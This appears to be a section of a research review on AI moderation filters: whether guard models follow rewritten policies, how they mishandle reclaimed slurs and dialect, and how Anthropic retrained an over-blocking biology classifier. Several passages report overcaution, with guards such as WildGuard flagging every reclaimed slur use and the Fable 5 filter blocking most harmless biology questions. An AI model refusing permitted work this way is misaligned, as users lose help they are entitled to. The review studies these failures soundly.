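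### Whether a filter follows the policy it receives

Rewriting a policy can help only if the new text changes the model's decisions. Majumdar and colleagues ran the guard model Llama Guard 4 with the harm categories it had learned in training, then with Bluesky's policy instead. They compared it with Llama 4, the general-purpose model Meta tuned to make the guard. They did the same with Shieldstral, a guard trained to apply whatever policy it receives, and its base model, Mistral.

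| Model and policy | F1 on random posts | Recall on random posts | Organisations' posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own categories | 0.14 | 0.42 | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky policy | 0.24 | 0.50 | 4.5% |
| Llama 4, Bluesky policy | 0.44 | 0.83 | 2.0% |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky policy | 0.13 | 0.96 | 7.3% |
| Mistral, Bluesky policy | 0.35 | 0.88 | 1.6% |

All the organisations' posts were harmless, so the last column is a false positive rate. Using Bluesky's policy cut Llama Guard's wrong flags on these posts by more than two thirds, and the guard also caught more of the harmful random posts. Some of its original errors therefore came from applying a different definition of harm. Llama Guard still remained far behind its base model, and the researchers conclude that guards trained on fixed categories are hard to steer. Shieldstral erred in the other direction, catching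 nearly all the harmful random posts but flagging about a third of all random posts.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether a model follows a change of policy. Its test set, PolicyShiftBench, pairs 265 images with 28 policies to make 2,000 cases. Nearly every image appears with both policies that allow it and policies that block it. For instance, a policy for medical education allows nudity in a medical picture, while a strict family policy blocks it.

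The main score is based on pairs of cases that have the same image and type of risk but opposite correct answers. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both cases correctly. A filter that ignores the policy and always gives an image the same verdict scores zero. One that blocks at random with probability p gets both answers right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

| Model | Accuracy | Pairs with both answers right |
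|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard 7B | 78.1% | 72.1% |

The scores in the first two rows are close to what a filter would get without using the policy. Llama Guard 4 did respond to Bluesky's policy, but many of the organisations' posts were probably far from the boundary of any rule. Song and colleagues chose images close to a boundary, where a single exception decides the answer.

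They trained their own guard, PolicyShiftGuard, on matched pairs in which one policy blocks an image and another allows it. Training adds a penalty unless the model's "unsafe" score is sufficiently higher under the blocking policy:

penalty = max(0, m − (score under blocking policy − score under allowing policy))

Suppose the required margin m is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.5. The scores differ by 0.5, which is 0.5 less than the margin, so the penalty is 0.5 and training pushes them further apart. Without this penalty, the larger model's average F1 fell from 76.9% to 59.2%. These training pairs keep the image the same and change the rule, whereas HaloGuard's kept the vocabulary similar and changed the purpose of the text.

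The training carried over only partly to new policies. PolicyShiftGuard's accuracy was 86.3% with policies like those in its training and 69.9% with unfamiliar ones. Gemini 3 Flash reached 78.3% on the unfamiliar policies. The answers used for scoring also contain some errors, because three models voted on what each image showed and software then applied the rules. People who judged a sample without seeing those answers agreed with them about 89% of the time.

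Deleting a rule is another way to check whether a guard uses it. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took texts that broke a rule and removed only that rule from the policy, which made "safe" the correct verdict. DynaGuard, a guard built to apply supplied policies, changed its verdict to "safe" in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general-purpose model, did so in 82% when it wrote out its reasoning first. The two had almost the same F1 with every rule in place, so a difference in general ability probably doesn't fully explain DynaGuard's lower rate.

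DynaGuard still blocked most of the texts after Li and colleagues removed the only rule against them, whereas a word list stops matching an entry once it is deleted. DynaGuard's accuracy also fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when they reordered the rules without changing their content. They ran these tests to argue for their own guard, but the results are consistent with those from PolicyShiftBench.

### Three slurs and the people who reclaimed them

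Reclaimed slurs are a harder test of wording because a policy can exempt them in one sentence, but a model may be unable to tell when the exemption applies. Chance and Chang tested this on the 300 posts containing the f-word, n-word or b-word that community members had judged for IYKYK. Those members had said whether each slur was reclaimed, assuming the author belonged to the group. Chance and Chang used the majority answer, which was "reclaimed" for about 59% of the posts.

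The study covered four moderation systems (Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and OpenAI's moderation service), four general-purpose models (including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) and Perspective API, which is about to close. All nine are older than the models in the Bluesky test.

Agreement with the majority answer, measured by Cohen's κ, ranged from −0.10 (worse than chance) to 0.30 and was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, only Llama 3.1 scored above zero, at 0.04. Labeling every post as reclaimed would have been correct about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's service did better, both with a longer prompt that defined the terms.

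WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs and almost every derogatory one, so on these posts it did no better than a list of the three slurs would. Its makers designed it mainly to judge requests to a chatbot, not social media posts, so these results are weak evidence of how well it does its intended job, but they would matter to a platform that used it to moderate posts. Llama Guard 3 also flagged most reclaimed uses of the f-word and n-word, nearly always as hate. Its written definition of hate covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people, and Chance and Chang argue that a faithful reading would leave out a slur used with pride.

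The low scores for the n-word are hard to interpret because the annotators hardly agreed. When Chance and colleagues counted pride and camaraderie together as reclaimed, agreement on the n-word was slightly lower than random labeling would produce (an alpha of −0.025). A majority vote among six people who disagree this much is a weak standard, and even a very good filter might not match it. We therefore can't tell from the scores how much worse these systems are at understanding Black users' language, although WildGuard's blanket flagging is a failure by any measure.

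Chance and Chang compared a short prompt that asked for a label without defining it with a longer one that defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory". The longer prompt raised F1 for OpenAI's service and two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Gemma 2, but lowered it for two others, Llama 3.1 and WildChat. The longer prompt also told the models to assume that the text's author belonged to the group, as the annotators had done, so some of the improvement may come from this instruction rather than the definitions.

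The definitions had a clearer effect on the models' explanations. With the short prompt, explanations for reclaimed uses of the b-word contained terms such as "affectionately" and "playful". With the longer prompt, explanations for all three slurs relied on "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride", which came from the definition in the prompt. Even when a model labeled the n-word derogatory, the most characteristic term in its explanation was "reclamatory", another word from the prompt. A moderator who read these explanations might think the model had applied the definition carefully when it had mostly repeated its wording.

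### One extra sentence in ShieldGemma's policy

ShieldGemma's hate speech policy prohibits racial slurs and allows positive references to protected groups. Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. With the threshold kept at 0.5, F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, so the new wording appears to have helped.

Scores fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. A fall of 0.13 changes the decision only for posts that started between 0.50 and 0.63. Chance and Chang conclude that the sentence made the filter more lenient in general but no better at telling the two uses apart.

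F1 can rise a lot this way. In this test, "reclaimed" is the category to find, so each reclaimed post the filter passes counts as a success. Suppose there are 100 posts, 59 reclaimed and 41 derogatory, with invented counts chosen to give the same F1 scores.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed posts passed | 20 of 59 | 38 of 59 |
| Derogatory posts passed | 10 of 41 | 22 of 41 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.63 |
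| Recall | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.64 |

The share of posts that pass rises by about 30 percentage points for both reclaimed and derogatory posts, so the filter is no better at telling them apart. It now misses 54% of derogatory posts, up from 24%. F1 still rises because most of the posts are reclaimed, and a filter that passed everything would score even higher, at 0.74. A developer could get much the same result by leaving the policy unchanged and raising the blocking threshold.

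The effect varied by slur. For the n-word, the sentence lowered scores by 0.15 for reclaimed uses and 0.13 for derogatory ones. For the b-word, it lowered scores slightly more for derogatory uses (0.05) than for reclaimed ones (0.02). The larger difference in the overall averages must therefore arise either because the sentence did help with the f-word or because the reclaimed and derogatory posts contained different mixes of slurs.

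### Telling the model who wrote the post

If the text doesn't reveal who is speaking, the developer could add that information to the prompt. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues tried this in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), two years before Chance and Chang's study. They turned tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles into 109 templates, which they filled with eight slurs for LGBTQ+ people.

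Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged the sentences. Two of them rated each sentence, once assuming that the writer belonged to the group the slur names and once assuming that the writer did not. They considered 15.5% of the sentences harmful from a member of the group and 82.4% harmful from an outsider. They agreed with each other far more than the IYKYK annotators did, with a κ of 0.80 for group members' posts and 0.60 for outsiders'. The researchers discarded 88 judgements on which the two annotators gave opposite answers.

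They then gave three language models, GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral, a definition of harm in which most criteria apply only to outsiders. Without information about the author, GPT-3.5 had a precision of 0.18 on posts by group members, compared with about 0.155 for flagging every post.

Telling the models in an added sentence that the author belonged to the group raised GPT-3.5's F1 for finding harmful posts from about 0.30 to 0.39, but hardly changed the other two models' scores. The researchers next added four worked examples with explanations, which showed the models how to use this information. GPT-3.5's F1 rose to 0.47 and LLaMA 2's to 0.53, while Mistral's fell to 0.30.

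The choice of slur also affected the models' scores more than the annotators' judgements. With the basic prompt, it accounted for at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores, compared with at most 5% for the annotators' judgements. The effect on the models shrank as the prompt gave more context.

The models also did badly on sentences that made it obvious the author belonged to the group, such as one that used a slur for the group and then the phrase "some of us". The reported precision and recall imply that GPT-3.5, with the basic prompt, flagged more than half of the harmless sentences of this kind. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may pick up such clues more reliably.

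### The biology filter on Claude Fable 5

Rewriting a description had a much larger effect on a filter that guards a chatbot against misuse in biology. Nolan (2026) reported the release of Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. A day later, The News International covered the model's refusals in *Why Anthropic's Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026).

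Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In testing, the company had found that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and a narrower filter would have taken weeks or months longer to build. When the filter flags a request, the system passes it to Opus 5, a less capable model, in what Anthropic calls a fallback. Constantin wrote in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the over-blocking "became a running joke" and that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task.

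The filter is a trained classifier, not a zero-shot one, so editing a prompt could not fix it. Its harm vocabulary is a constitution, Anthropic's term for a set of written rules that separate allowed from restricted content. Over several weeks, Anthropic's staff rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then made new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. HaloGuard's developers used the same method. With it, a new exception affects the filter only through the examples made from it, but unlike a prompt edit, it can change what the classifier has learned.

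In August 2026, Anthropic reported that the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology would now usually get through. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, along with requests that are very likely harmless but fall within a safety margin.

Anthropic published much less about the harmful requests. It says it checked that the retrained filter "would still generally trigger" for harmful requests and for dual-use research, which can be used for both medicine and weapons. It gave no miss rate for either version of the filter, so outsiders can't tell whether the new one catches as much as the old one.

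The 85% figure can't answer that question, because a fallback may be right or wrong. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, of which 50 were for dangerous requests, and the new one causes 150. If it still catches all 50 dangerous requests, wrong fallbacks have dropped from 950 to 100. If it catches only 20, they have dropped from 950 to 130. The number of fallbacks falls by 85% either way, but in the second case 30 dangerous requests get through. (These counts are invented.)

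It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the classifier becoming more accurate. Anthropic says it is now better at recognising subtle differences between harmless and dual-use requests. But the company also narrowed the range of requests it wanted to block, which would have reduced fallbacks even with no gain in accuracy.

### Three faults that look alike to the user

A person whose post disappears sees the same result whatever the cause. But the descriptions in the cases above have three different faults, and rewriting affects each one differently.

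A filter may apply its rules correctly and still flag harmless material because the rules are too broad. Fable 5's filter had this fault at launch, and so did Meta's ban on calling certain people "shaheed". Rewriting the rules can fix this, but some harmful material near the old boundary may then pass, so any report of fewer wrong flags should also give the miss rate. The filter may also need retraining to follow the new rules.

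A rule can be broadly right but lack an exception for a recognisable kind of harmless text. The f-slur is also British slang for a cigarette, and one post in IYKYK remarked that smoking 20 at once was insane. Perspective's score for the post was 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would have reported it if its author belonged to the group the slur targets. A written policy could exempt this meaning in a few words, and the mention of smoking shows that the exemption applies. Rewording the rule can fix this kind of error if the text contains such evidence and the model follows the exception. Tests by Song and colleagues and by Li and colleagues suggest that many guards often don't follow exceptions.

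An instruction not to treat African American English (AAE) as a sign of abuse would be an exception of this kind, since the dialect is visible in the text. In an experiment, Sap and colleagues found that giving human annotators information about dialect made them less likely to call AAE tweets offensive. It is not yet known whether a similar sentence in a policy would help a guard model. Majumdar and colleagues did not compare errors between groups, so their results don't show whether detailed rules reduced wrong flags equally for everyone.

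A filter that receives only the text must treat a sentence the same way whoever wrote it. If the sentence is friendly from one person and abusive from another, the filter will be wrong about one of them, however well the policy describes the difference. Chance and colleagues found this pattern when they compared Perspective's scores for posts containing the n-word with the share of annotators who would report each post. The average gap was 0.14 when annotators supposed that the author was an outsider and 0.42 when they supposed that the author was Black. The posts and scores were the same in both comparisons.

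Dorn and colleagues' figures show how much a filter can gain from knowing whether a writer belongs to the group a slur targets. If group members and outsiders each wrote half of their sentences, a filter that flagged everything would be wrong about 51% of the time, and one that passed everything about 49%. A rule that ignored the words and flagged only outsiders would be wrong about 17% of the time. That rule would be a poor way to moderate ordinary posts, because the sentences tested all contain slurs and came from tweets that seemed non-derogatory.

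Rewording the description can change what the filter assumes about an author, but it can't establish whether the author belongs to the group a slur targets. Chance and Chang's longer prompt assumes that the author does, which protects reclaimed uses but also excuses some attacks. Meta's policy allows a slur only if the writer's intention is clear, so people who have reclaimed the word have to make their intention clear when they use it.

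In biology, Anthropic is trying to get the missing information from outside the text. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may ask about growing a virus in the same words. The company's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals more permissive safeguards on some of its models. A laboratory can show what work it does, but a social media platform that wanted to do the same for slurs would have to ask its users about their race or sexuality, or guess at it.

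Knowing that an author belongs to the group a slur refers to wouldn't settle every case. Dorn and colleagues' annotators still considered 15.5% of the sentences harmful when the author was a member of the group, often because the slur was aimed at someone else. Chance and Chang recommend sending posts whose meaning depends on the speaker to human reviewers, and involving the affected communities in writing the rules. Reviewers have more information than a filter that reads one post only if they can also see context such as the conversation and the author's profile.
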